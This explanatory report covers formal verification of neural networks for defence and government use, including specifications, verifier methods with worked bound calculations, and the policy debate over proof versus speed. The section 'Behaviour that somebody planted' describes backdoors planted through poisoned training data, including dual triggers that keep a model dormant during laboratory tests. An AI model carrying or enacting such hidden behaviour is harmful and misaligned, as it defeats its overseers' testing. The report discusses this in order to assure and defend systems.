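# Formal verification of AI components for military and government systems

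## What is formal verification, and which parts of an AI system can it be applied to?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. The system can be a program, a chip or a trained model, and the property can be as simple as "this program never divides by zero". The first principled methods date from the late 1960s, when Robert Floyd, Tony Hoare and Peter Naur showed how to reason about programs in logic. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) describes the early results as pen-and-paper proofs about tiny programs. Programs of realistic size need proofs far too long to write by hand, so researchers built tools that automate most of the proving. Aircraft makers now use such tools on safety-critical flight software.

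Formal verification belongs to a wider family, formal methods, which takes in all the mathematical techniques for specifying, building and checking systems. Some members of the family prove nothing. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for government test teams, counts model-based testing as a formal method: a tool generates test cases from a mathematical description of the inputs and outputs, and somebody still has to run them. (The department is better known as the Pentagon, and the administration has called it the Department of War since 2025.)

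AI makes proof harder because part of the system is a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that someone wrote. The rest of a fielded AI system is ordinary software, hardware and people. A demand for "verified AI" therefore means little unless it specifies which part of the system must be verified and which property must be proved.

### One test, one proof

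Consider a program of a single line, which takes a whole number x and strips off the minus sign if there is one:

`return x < 0 ? -x : x;`

Suppose a program returns −x if x is below zero and x otherwise, and its owner wants the result never to be negative. A tester who runs it on −5 and gets 5 has confirmed the property for that number, and a thousand more runs would confirm it for a thousand more. A proof can cover every whole number in two steps. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative. There are no other cases, so this proves the property for every whole number without running the program.

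On a real computer, though, the property can fail. An ordinary integer in the language Java has 32 bits and runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. The lowest of these numbers has no positive counterpart in the range, so when the program reverses its sign, the result wraps around to −2,147,483,648 again. This number is a counterexample, a concrete input for which the property fails. A million random tests would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it. The proof did not reveal it because it relied on the assumption that the machine's numbers behave like the whole numbers of mathematics. The same problem can arise with AI models. Most formal methods use exact real numbers, as the Department of Defense warns, while many models run on rather coarse approximations of them.

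A specification fixes this problem by stating exactly what is being proved, including the inputs and conditions it covers. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, describe the usual form as a set of preconditions on the input and postconditions on the output. Here the precondition is that x lies between −2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,647, and the postcondition is that the result is zero or more. With that precondition, the two-step proof also holds on the real machine.

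A tester could run this program on all 4.3 billion possible inputs, and that would be as valid as any other proof. This method is impossible for programs that take photographs as input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits.

### Sound and complete

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a model has a property or to find an input that violates that property. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a verdict.

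A verifier can be sound without being complete. For example, a program that returns x − x, for x between 0 and 10, always returns zero. A crude verifier that tracks only ranges treats the two x's as separate numbers between 0 and 10, and calculates that their difference lies between −10 and 10. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the result is never negative, so the verifier has to answer "unknown" or raise a false alarm. Dolcetti and colleagues therefore allow for three outcomes: the property holds, the property fails, or the method cannot determine which, for instance because it ran out of time.

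This problem cannot be eliminated in general, because Rice's theorem, a classic result in the theory of computation, implies that no tool can correctly decide for every program whether the program is correct. Urban and Miné describe what tool builders can give up instead. Proof assistants, which check every step of an argument with a small trusted core, give up automation, so a person has to guide them, often for a long time. Model checkers explore every state of a finite model and are automatic, sound and complete, but if the real system is too large, somebody must first create a simplified version, and the guarantee then covers only that version. Static analysers based on abstract interpretation work directly on the source code without help from the user, but they overestimate what the program might do, much as the range-tracking verifier did, and this leads to false alarms.

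Safety engineers insist on soundness because an unsound verifier, however good, can miss errors, as testing can. According to Urban and Miné, testing and reviews accounted for more than half the cost of developing avionics software, and a revision of the industry's standard in the 2010s allowed manufacturers to use sound formal methods for part of this verification. In one set of proofs about individual functions in aircraft code, an automatic solver handled 95% of the proof obligations and engineers helped with the rest. These proofs can partly replace the tests that engineers used to run on each function.

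### Built to the specification, or the right specification?

A program that always returns 7 also satisfies the specification above, because 7 is not negative. It would pass verification but be useless to anyone who wanted a program that removes minus signs. Validation is meant to catch this kind of problem.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, takes its definitions of verification and validation from the international quality standard ISO 9000. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification* (2025) defines verification as checking that a product meets the specifications its builders worked to, and validation as checking that it meets the requirements of its intended use. Unlike verification, validation therefore requires knowledge of the user and the setting. Both are part of TEVV (test, evaluation,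 verification and validation), the official name for all checks before and after a system is fielded. NIST treats evaluation as the general term, verification and validation as evaluations with particular goals, and testing as one method among many. Under this scheme, formal verification is another method, used for verification. The scheme is provisional because NIST still had only an outline of the standard at the end of July 2026.

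In the Department of Defense's glossary, "verification" and "validation" refer to simulations and data, so a Pentagon programme can report that it has verified a model without having proved anything about a neural network. Machine-learning engineers use "validation data" to mean examples they hold back to tune a model during training.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its inputs are numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel or the entries on a claim form. Each neuron in the first row multiplies every input by a weight, then adds the products and a constant of its own to get a sum, z. The neuron passes on max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers call this step ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. The next row does the same with the numbers it receives, and so on to the last row, whose sums are the answer,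 for example one score for each possible label. Some networks use other functions in place of ReLU.

A network of two neurons can do the same job as the one-line program. The first neuron computes max(0, x), the second computes max(0, −x), and the output adds them together. For x = −5, the neurons give 0 and 5, so the output is 5. With exact arithmetic, it is easy to prove that the output is never negative, because it is the sum of two numbers that are never negative. If a single weight is changed so that the output subtracts the second neuron instead of adding it, the network returns −5 for −5 and the property no longer holds. The code is still the same sequence of multiply, add, take the maximum, multiply and add, and it would also be the same for a network that recognises tanks.

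This is why an inspector learns so little from reading the source code of a learned component. When a programmer writes "if income exceeds the limit, refuse the claim", a colleague can find that rule in the code, but in a network the rule, if there is one, is spread across the weights. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, point out in their 2025 report *Defense Software for a Contested Future* that traditional design and code reviews may give little evidence about whether such a component is safe, because training sets the values of its parameters, which can number in the billions.

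A specification does not guide the training either. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to shrink a "loss function", a measure of the model's errors on the training examples. The errors rarely reach zero, and even zero would not guarantee anything about new images. The same report reproduces a well-known kind of failure, in which a change too slight for the eye to notice led the image network AlexNet to label a school bus an ostrich. Engineers can apply formal methods to ordinary software as they specify, design, code and test it, but a network has no behaviour to examine until they have trained it.

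### Five layers of a fielded system

A fielded neural network is always part of a larger system. NIST considered drafting a standard map of the "AI stack" but chose other topics for its pilot project, so authors divide these systems in different ways. Five layers are enough to show the main differences. (These are not the layers of neurons inside a network.) Two invented but ordinary examples show what each layer contains: a military drone that recognises objects in camera images, and a government office that screens benefit claims for error and fraud.

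| Layer | Drone | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Network that labels objects in each picture | Network that scores each claim |
| Software that runs the model | Code that resizes the picture, loads the weights and does the arithmetic | Code that turns a claim form into numbers and feeds them to the network |
| Hardware | Onboard processor and camera | Server in a data centre |
| Surrounding application and its monitors | Flight and targeting software, with a monitor that enforces the permitted area | Case-management system, with a rule that sends high scores to staff |
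| People | Operator who confirms or rejects a target | Caseworker who pays, queries or refuses the claim |

For the trained model, a property links a set of inputs to the outputs allowed for them. The most common property is local robustness, which means that the model's answer stays the same for all small changes to one given input. For the drone, the property might be "if no pixel of this photograph changes by more than two brightness levels, the label remains 'bus'." This property is narrow, but it appeals partly because it is easy to write down, whereas nobody can write a mathematical definition of all the pictures that show a bus. Properties are easier to define for the benefits office's model because its inputs have meanings. For example, two claims that differ only in the applicant's sex must receive the same score. Engineers can likewise specify that a model that helps to run a power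 grid never recommends a load above a line's rating for any sensor readings within given limits. Whether a verifier can determine that a property holds depends heavily on the model's size, and NIST considers formal verification "not generally achievable" for large models.

For the software that runs the model, the properties to prove are similar to those programmers have proved for decades: the code never writes outside its own memory, never locks up, and always produces data in the format that the next program expects. These properties do not depend on what the network has learned. In *High Voltage*, the company Galois describes a project that aims to prove two typical properties of about 1,200 lines of Linux kernel code that set up encrypted connections. The machine-checked proof would show that the code satisfies its protocol's specification and is memory safe.

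Chips are well suited to proof because they have a finite number of states, and Urban and Miné name Intel among the firms that have used model checking on them. A property for this layer might be that the multiplication circuit returns the result the arithmetic standard prescribes for every pair of inputs. A proof about the processor does not cover mud on the camera lens or glare from the sun. Those belong to the operating conditions, the range of environments and inputs for which a system is designed and approved.

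For the application surrounding the model, engineers can specify what the system must never do, whatever the model outputs. For example, a drone must never leave its permitted area, and a benefits system must never refuse a claim without a caseworker's decision. One such arrangement is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks an unproved controller in operation and switches to a trusted one before the system crosses a safety limit. These properties appeal to engineers because proving them may not require analysing the inside of the network.

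Formal verification can cover a system's software but not the behaviour of the people who use it. It can prove that the drone's software releases no weapon until two officers have each pressed a button, but only trials can support the claim that the officers looked at the picture first, with results such as "operators caught nine wrong labels out of ten". The Pentagon's digital and AI office has listed 13 human factors for testers to examine, including workload and whether operators' trust matches the system's real performance. The Department of Defense reports that no off-the-shelf measurement exists for two of them.

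Proofs about separate layers of a system can be combined only if the assumptions of each one are guaranteed elsewhere. In the aircraft software practice that Urban and Miné describe, the proofs of individual functions assume that the program contains no invalid memory references, and a separate analyser checks the whole program for them. A compiler that has been proved correct then ensures that the results for the source code also hold for the instructions the processor executes. Dolcetti and colleagues want the same discipline for AI, arguing that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are. The learned component is difficult to fit into this scheme because the targeting software can rely only on what has been proved about the recogniser, and that proof may cover only small changes to a few photographs.

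## Why do some people want proof before AI enters military or government use?

In an April 2025 Defense One essay, *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof*, Anjana Rajan and Jonathan Ring called for mathematical proof in every system the US defence community builds. Both had worked on technology security in the White House from 2022 to 2025 as senior officials under the National Cyber Director. They argued that testing shows only that a system works under test conditions, and that AI weapons will meet conditions no tester created. Several separate arguments support this demand, some much better than others, and some of the people who make them want something other than proof.

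### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a buyer wants evidence that a drone's recogniser mislabels fewer than one picture in 10,000. If the recogniser fails on each picture independently with probability p, it labels n pictures in a row correctly with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A test of n pictures with no errors gives the buyer 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below p if a recogniser with failure rate p would have at most a 5% chance of passing, so that (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For small p, the smallest such n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The buyer therefore needs to test about 30,000 pictures without an error.

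Showing that the error rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 pictures without a single mistake. One mistake raises the number to about 47,000, and if the engineers retrain the network to fix it, the count starts again because they now have a different network. This is tedious but feasible, since one person spending ten seconds on each picture could check 30,000 labels in 83 hours.

But by the same rule, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for a single copy or 342 years for a thousand copies running day and night. Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, made this case for aircraft controls in the early 1990s in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would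 run for about ten billion hours, on average, before its first failure. Ten thousand copies would need 114 years to produce one failure, and the makers of such systems can rarely afford to test more than ten.

Butler and Finelli also checked whether repairs improve a program quickly enough. One experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. On that trend, it would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

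The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. According to *Certified Control* (2021), they would have to drive 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that they kill people less often than human drivers, who cause about one death per 100 million miles. At the time, Waymo claimed to have driven 20 million miles.

The argument is weaker for slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a program that makes one decision a day, but that testers can run ten times a second, would need only 1.3 years of testing for the same target. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) adds that many embedded programs are small enough to test millions of times, and a few can be tested on every possible input. A benefits office's scoring model might fall into this group, but someone has to know the right score for each test claim.

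Proof avoids the need to count failures in tests. Butler and Finelli treat software as either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, and a proof can establish which without a single trial. For flight code, this is a real alternative to testing. But an image recogniser that mislabels one picture in 10,000 is already known to be incorrect in this sense. Its buyer has to settle for proof of a narrower property or for an error rate, which has to be measured by testing.

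### Inputs that an enemy chooses

This counting assumes that the test inputs resemble the ones the system will later receive, but an enemy can choose inputs that don't. Random tests would almost never include the one integer that breaks the minus-sign program, while an attacker who has read the code can enter it on the first attempt.

Military recognisers face attackers who try to fool them. *VFACamou* (2026) presents camouflage clothing that sharply lowered the detection rates of several recognisers in drone footage while still blending into its surroundings to the human eye. NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning (2025) contrasts the field with cryptography, where some methods have a formal proof of security under stated conditions. The learning algorithms in wide use have no such proof. NIST warns that engineers adopt most defences because they appear to work, and that the next attack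 may get past them.

Red teams, who play the attacker, do better than random sampling because they search for failures. But when a red team finds nothing, the result depends on how hard and how skilfully it looked, and nobody can convert that result into a failure rate. Probably the best reason to want a proof is that it covers every input in a set, so it holds no matter who picks the input.

The enemy can still make changes that the proof does not cover. For example, a verifier may have proved that no change of up to two brightness levels per pixel turns the label "soldier" into "background". The enemy will instead wear a printed jacket, which changes thousands of pixels by far more than two levels.

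### Behaviour that somebody planted

An attacker may tamper with a model before anyone tests it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, worry that foreign intelligence services or insiders could plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase or visual mark. For example, a weapon could decline to engage any target that carries a certain marking. They cite an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, planted a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters using only 250 malicious documents in the training data. An attacker can also make the backdoor require two triggers at once, so that it stays inactive while the developer tests the model in the laboratory.

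If a backdoor's trigger is a string of twelve random letters, there are about 95 million billion candidates. A buyer could run 30 million clean tests and still learn almost nothing about whether the model has such a backdoor. The backdoor causes no failures in ordinary use until the attacker supplies the string.

President Trump addressed this concern in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed in June. The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable a system they depend on, or materially modify it without the government's approval. The agencies are to do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract gives the government a legal claim against a dishonest supplier, but it does not help anyone find the trigger.

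Instead of proof, Banerjee and Aarne recommend better security at the laboratories, audits of training data and models, and monitoring in operation. They include monitoring because certainty about a model's integrity may never be achieved. Their choice not to ask for proof is reasonable, since proving that a model has no planted behaviour would first require a precise description of that behaviour.

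### What a late repair costs

Another reason to want proof first is that once other systems and procedures depend on a component, replacing it costs far more than getting it right would have. Mills, Kapadia and Price (2025) apply this argument to the US Army in *Correct by Construction for LSCOA*. They quote Major General Jake Kwon, who directs strategic operations at Army headquarters: "We can ill afford to retrofit our weapons systems after they're fielded." They complain that the Pentagon has learned to accept vulnerable software and patch it afterwards. In a long war, a unit may have no connection to receive the patch, or the patch may break its equipment.

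AI can make problems found after deployment harder to fix, because its output can remain in use after the system is replaced. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding assistant that Chinese intelligence has compromised. It writes most new American software for nine months before anyone notices, and by then nobody can separate the safe code from the compromised code. Replacing the assistant would be easier than replacing the code it wrote. On a smaller scale, a benefits office that had relied on bad scores for two years could replace the model in an afternoon, but it would also have to reopen thousands of claims and retrain caseworkers who had stopped checking the scores.

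This argument supports finding faults early by any means. Mills and colleagues' further argument for proof comes from ordinary software. They report an estimate by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, that broad use of formal methods could remove 80 to 90% of the military's cyber vulnerabilities. They also concede that formal methods are not a complete solution, and that DARPA is still exploring how to secure large neural networks.

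The Department of War (2026) instead prefers modular systems whose parts other firms can replace "at commercial velocity". Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, told programme managers to buy such systems in the AI strategy he signed in January. That would make it cheaper to replace a bad model, but the benefits office would still have to reopen its claims.

### Conditions "not yet imagined"

Rajan and Ring go further. They write that a proof guarantees a system will behave as intended in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". They compare a system to a chain. A tester checks each link in turn and may miss a weak one, while a proof shows that the whole chain holds, however long it is.

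They are right only about inputs within the specified set. The proof about the minus-sign program covers billions of integers that nobody has thought about, but all of them are in that set. Their own comparison with a chain illustrates the limit. They write that the proof begins by laying down what the chain is made of, how much force it must withstand and how the links connect. A chain proved for ten tonnes may snap at twelve. One proved for dry air may rust through in sea water, a condition the specification will leave out if nobody thinks of it.

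The main example given by people who want proof is an air-defence system in the Taiwan Strait that has seconds to stop a missile while China corrupts its sensor data. Proof helps only if someone has specified what the system must do with corrupted data and has described the corruption well enough. Otherwise the software may meet its specification and still fire at a false radar track.

The successes that Rajan and Ring cite also involve code that people wrote: Amazon's cloud infrastructure, and a quadcopter whose formally verified flight software withstood expert hackers in DARPA's HACMS programme. Rajan and Ring stress that AI systems learn and adapt faster than any human can follow. If so, a proof about one set of weights would no longer apply after the first update.

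NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. Proof is suited to reliability, but it can contribute to robustness only as far as someone has written down the unintended conditions.

### The price of waiting

In his January strategy, Hegseth argues bluntly against delay, saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the latest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. He lists test and evaluation among the "blockers", and a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not in statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech that month in which he said the department now treats such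 barriers as "operational risks".

There is a sound argument for not waiting for proof. In the meantime, soldiers keep using the old method, which also makes mistakes. Suppose an unproved recogniser mislabels one vehicle in 1,000 and tired analysts mislabel one in 100. Waiting would then lead to nine extra errors for every 1,000 vehicles. If the proof takes six months, the model will also have been replaced under the 30-day rule long before the proof is ready. But Hegseth doesn't estimate the risk of waiting or of deploying without proof, so his claim is a judgement that might be right for a logistics planner and wrong for a weapon.

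Trump took a similar position in June, telling agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also demanding rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets NSPM-11 as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, accuses the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only.

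Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, are harder for the Pentagon to dismiss because they agree that many of the barriers had to go. They ask whether the department can evaluate AI before deploying it. In May it went from one supplier of frontier AI on its most secret networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. They also object that Trump neither put an office in charge of assurance nor directed money to it. That is a little unfair, since he gave senior defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), but it is still unclear who will apply them. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that haste can be self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model when nobody has established how it fails, and then they work around it.

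In Congress, the complaints are about oversight. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote in September that agencies had put adoption ahead of "effective governance". *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (IANS, 2026) reports that they asked inspectors general to investigate reported failures, including a strike at Minab in Iran. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October bill that would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors. The Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office was short of staff, with three of its ten posts filled by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). An office of three could not review many proofs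 either, because someone has to read each specification and decide whether it describes the right thing.

### Reviewers and small first fleets

Money spent on proof cannot be spent on other safeguards, some of which are cheap. If an image recogniser gets one label in 1,000 wrong and an operator catches nine out of ten of those errors, only one label in 10,000 is wrong and missed, without a formal proof. This holds only if the operator has time to look and is as accurate on the images that fooled the network as on any others.

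Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September doubted the first of these assumptions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports their view that human approval may not amount to control, because AI shortens the time a person has to intervene. Kane and Chaudhry worry more that people will defer to the AI, since a fluent recommendation with precise coordinates is hard to contradict. They note that US forces used AI to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 campaign against Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Seven reviewers on duty around the clock could still have given each target ten minutes, so the number alone does not rule out a real check. Only trials can establish whether the reviewers would overrule the AI.

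Staged fielding is the other alternative to proof. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes the problem it is meant to solve: only large-scale deployment can show how safe a car is, but nobody can justify large-scale deployment without that evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains how aviation handles this problem. An airliner type may make a hundred million flights or more in its lifetime, but perhaps only a thousand test flights before certification. At first, the regulator needs confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months, and their record then supports a larger fleet.

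For example, suppose the assessors are 90% sure, from reviews and proofs, that the software has no dangerous fault. After a thousand clean test flights, they can be at least 97% sure that the next thousand will also be clean, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version would be. For the next hundred million flights, that minimum is barely above 90%. Much of this confidence comes from the initial 90%, and for ordinary software a proof is a good way to justify that figure. For a recogniser that everybody knows is faulty, the initial figure is zero, and the assessors have to go back to estimating error rates.

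Assessors also need good records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a car's safety monitor that errs four times in 50,000 decisions. The errors could be needless braking or missed dangers. If the log does not distinguish them, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. Military records may well be worse, because investigators can take months to learn who was in a building, or may never find out.

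For a benefits office, deploying AI in stages seems better than requiring proof first. The office can start with a hundred claims a day, recheck them all by hand, and expand as the system's record grows. Staged deployment is a much weaker safeguard against an enemy, because an enemy who knows of a trigger planted in the system, or a pattern that hides soldiers from drones, has every reason to save it until the system is in general use.

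### Reading too much into a certificate

Proof can also do harm if people misunderstand it. An officer who hears that a recogniser is "formally verified" may stop looking at the pictures, although the proof covers only small changes to 500 photographs. Kane and Chaudhry describe automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine, as well documented. That research concerns machines' advice, not certificates, so it makes the worry plausible but doesn't measure it. A test score of 99.9% can lead to the same mistake. A simple partial remedy is to print the proven property on the certificate. The wording "Label unchanged if no pixel changes by more than two brightness levels, on these 500 photographs" would mislead fewer officers than the word "verified".

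## How does a verifier prove something about a neural network?

Most properties that researchers prove about neural networks have the form "for all x in X, f(x) lies in Y", where f is the network, X is the set of inputs that the specification covers, and Y is the set of outputs it allows. For the drone's recogniser, X could be every picture that differs from one photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and Y every list of scores in which "bus" has the highest score. The benefits office's rule also has this form if x is a pair of claims that differ only in the applicant's sex, f runs the network on both, and Y contains only pairs of equal scores.

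A verifier tests the statement by searching for a counterexample, an x in X whose output lies outside Y. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, define a query as a region of inputs, a region of undesired outputs, and the question of whether any input in the first region produces an output in the second. The tools' annual competition follows the same convention. Its specification files describe counterexamples, and a tool proves a property by showing that no input fits the description, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. One reason to search for counterexamples is that anyone can check one by running the network on it. Another is that mathematicians already had good solvers for systems of inequalities, which either find a solution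 or show that there is none.

Failing to find an input that fools a network does not prove that none exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a handwritten eight. A standard attack took 200 steps from each of ten random starting points and found no small change to the image that fooled the network. An exhaustive search then found a change of the same size that made the network classify the eight as a two. A verifier therefore has to rule out errors on inputs it has not tried, which it does by calculating bounds.

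A network with two neurons is enough to show how. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5).

The property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The two neurons output a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the network outputs y = a − b. A graph would show that the property is true, because y is zero for negative x, rises with x until both reach 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. Nobody can draw the graph of a network with thousands of inputs, so the verifier has to use steps that also work for networks that large.

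### Interval bounds

The cheapest method is to calculate a range for every number in the network, from the input forwards:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so a = max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1.
- x − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, so b = max(0, x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5.
- y = a − b is therefore at most 1 − 0 = 1 and at least 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

The upper bound of 1 is correct, but it neither proves nor disproves that y ≤ 0.6. y can't equal 1, because that would require a = 1 and b = 0, and therefore x = 1 and x ≤ 0.5 at the same time. The method doesn't account for both neurons having the same input x, just as the range-tracking verifier didn't account for both terms in x − x being the same.

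For a layer with many neurons, Gowal and colleagues store each range as a centre and a radius. The centres pass through the layer's weights and constants as ordinary inputs would, while the radii pass through the absolute values of the weights. In the example, a has centre 0.5 and radius 0.5, and b has centre 0.25 and radius 0.25. The output has centre 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 and radius 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, which is the range from −0.5 to 1 again. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

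### Linear relaxation

A verifier gets tighter bounds if it also tracks how each neuron depends on the input. ReLU complicates this because its graph has a kink at zero. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three cases for a neuron whose sum z lies between l and u. If l is zero or more, the neuron outputs z. If u is zero or less, it outputs zero. If l is negative and u is positive, either could happen, so the verifier replaces the kinked graph with a triangle around it. The neuron's output is then at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the straight line joining the two ends of the graph.

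Both neurons in the example are undecided. For a, with l = −1 and u = 1, the upper line is

a ≤ 1 · (x + 1)/(1 + 1) = (x + 1)/2.

Because y subtracts b, an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on b. The triangle gives b ≥ 0 and b ≥ x − 0.5. It follows that b ≥ α(x − 0.5) for any α between 0 and 1, since shrinking a positive number makes it smaller and a negative number stays below zero. Combining the two bounds gives

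y = a − b ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α.

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end of the range:

- At x = 1 it equals 0.5 − α + 0.5 + 0.5α = 1 − 0.5α.
- At x = −1 it equals −0.5 + α + 0.5 + 0.5α = 1.5α.

The larger of these two numbers is smallest when they are equal. Setting 1 − 0.5α = 1.5α gives α = 0.5, which makes both numbers 0.75.

So y ≤ 0.75, which is better than 1 but still not enough. The choice of α matters, because α = 1 would have given 1.5, which is worse than plain intervals. In a large network, each undecided neuron can have its own α, and the verifier tunes them all by gradient steps, much as training tunes weights.

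No choice of lines inside these triangles can improve on 0.75, because at x = 0.5 the relaxation allows a = 0.75 and b = 0, although the real network has a = 0.5. Relaxing the two neurons together instead of separately would give the exact answer of 0.5. Urban and Miné describe tools that do this for small groups of neurons and get more precise bounds than tools that treat each neuron alone.

### Branch and bound

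The remaining error comes from not knowing whether the first neuron is on or off. The verifier can remove this error by considering the two cases separately, which here means splitting the input range at x = 0.

If x lies between −1 and 0, the first neuron is off, so a = 0. The second neuron's sum, x − 0.5, lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so b = 0 as well. Therefore y = 0 − 0 = 0.

If x lies between 0 and 1, the first neuron is on and a = x exactly. The second neuron's sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so it is still undecided, but b ≥ α(x − 0.5) still holds. Taking α = 1 gives

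y = a − b ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

Every x between −1 and 1 falls into one of these cases, so y ≤ 0.5, which proves that y ≤ 0.6. The verifier did not have to split the second neuron. The same split would not have helped with plain intervals, because a would still range up to 1 and b down to 0. The verifier would instead have to cut the input range into five pieces, at 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

This procedure is called branch and bound, and most modern verifiers use it. They calculate bounds, stop if the bounds prove the property, and otherwise split a neuron and repeat the calculation on each half. They also stop if they find a counterexample. Suppose the property had been y ≤ 0.4. The bound of 0.5 would not have proved it, so the verifier would have split the second neuron too. For x between 0.5 and 1, both neurons are on and y = x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5, so x = 0.7, for example, breaks the property.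 The method is complete because once the verifier has split every undecided neuron, the network is a linear formula in each piece and the verifier no longer needs to approximate it.

In this example the split only shortened the input range, but deep inside a network, a condition such as "this neuron's sum is positive" restricts a complicated combination of inputs. Linear-programming solvers can handle such conditions but are slow, and the fast bounding methods used to ignore them. Wang and colleagues found a way to include them in the fast methods. If a split guarantees that a sum z is zero or more, adding βz to an upper bound, for any β ≥ 0, keeps the bound valid for every input that obeys the split. The verifier picks the β that gives the lowest bound. On a common set of image problems, this was up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with a linear-programming solver, partly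 because the calculation runs well on graphics processors.

The tree of cases can still become enormous. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), which covers general activation functions as well as ReLU, describes the growth as exponential and explains that verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to limit it. Elsaleh and colleagues save work by recording combinations of neuron states that are impossible. In the example, the first neuron can't be off while the second is on, because that would need x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5. The combination stays impossible for any narrower range of inputs, so a verifier that has found it once can skip it in later queries. This helps when engineers look for the largest change to a picture that leaves the network's answer the same, since they run many similar queries. The speed-up was at most 1.9 times, which is useful but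 small compared with the growth of the tree.

### Exact solvers

Verifiers can also hand the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. In mixed-integer programming, some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, so each undecided neuron can have a switch that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. Urban and Miné give the standard encoding. For the first neuron in the example, with switch d, it consists of the inequalities

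0 ≤ a ≤ d and x ≤ a ≤ x + (1 − d).

If d = 1, these force a = x. If d = 0, they force a = 0 and x ≤ 0. For the second neuron, with switch e and a sum between −1.5 and 0.5, the inequalities are

0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5e and x − 0.5 ≤ b ≤ x − 0.5 + 1.5(1 − e).

The solver looks for the largest possible y = a − b. There are four settings of the switches:

| d | e | What the inequalities imply | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|
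| 0 | 0 | x ≤ 0, a = 0, b = 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5 | Impossible |
| 1 | 0 | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5, a = x, b = 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | x ≥ 0.5, a = x, b = x − 0.5 | 0.5 |

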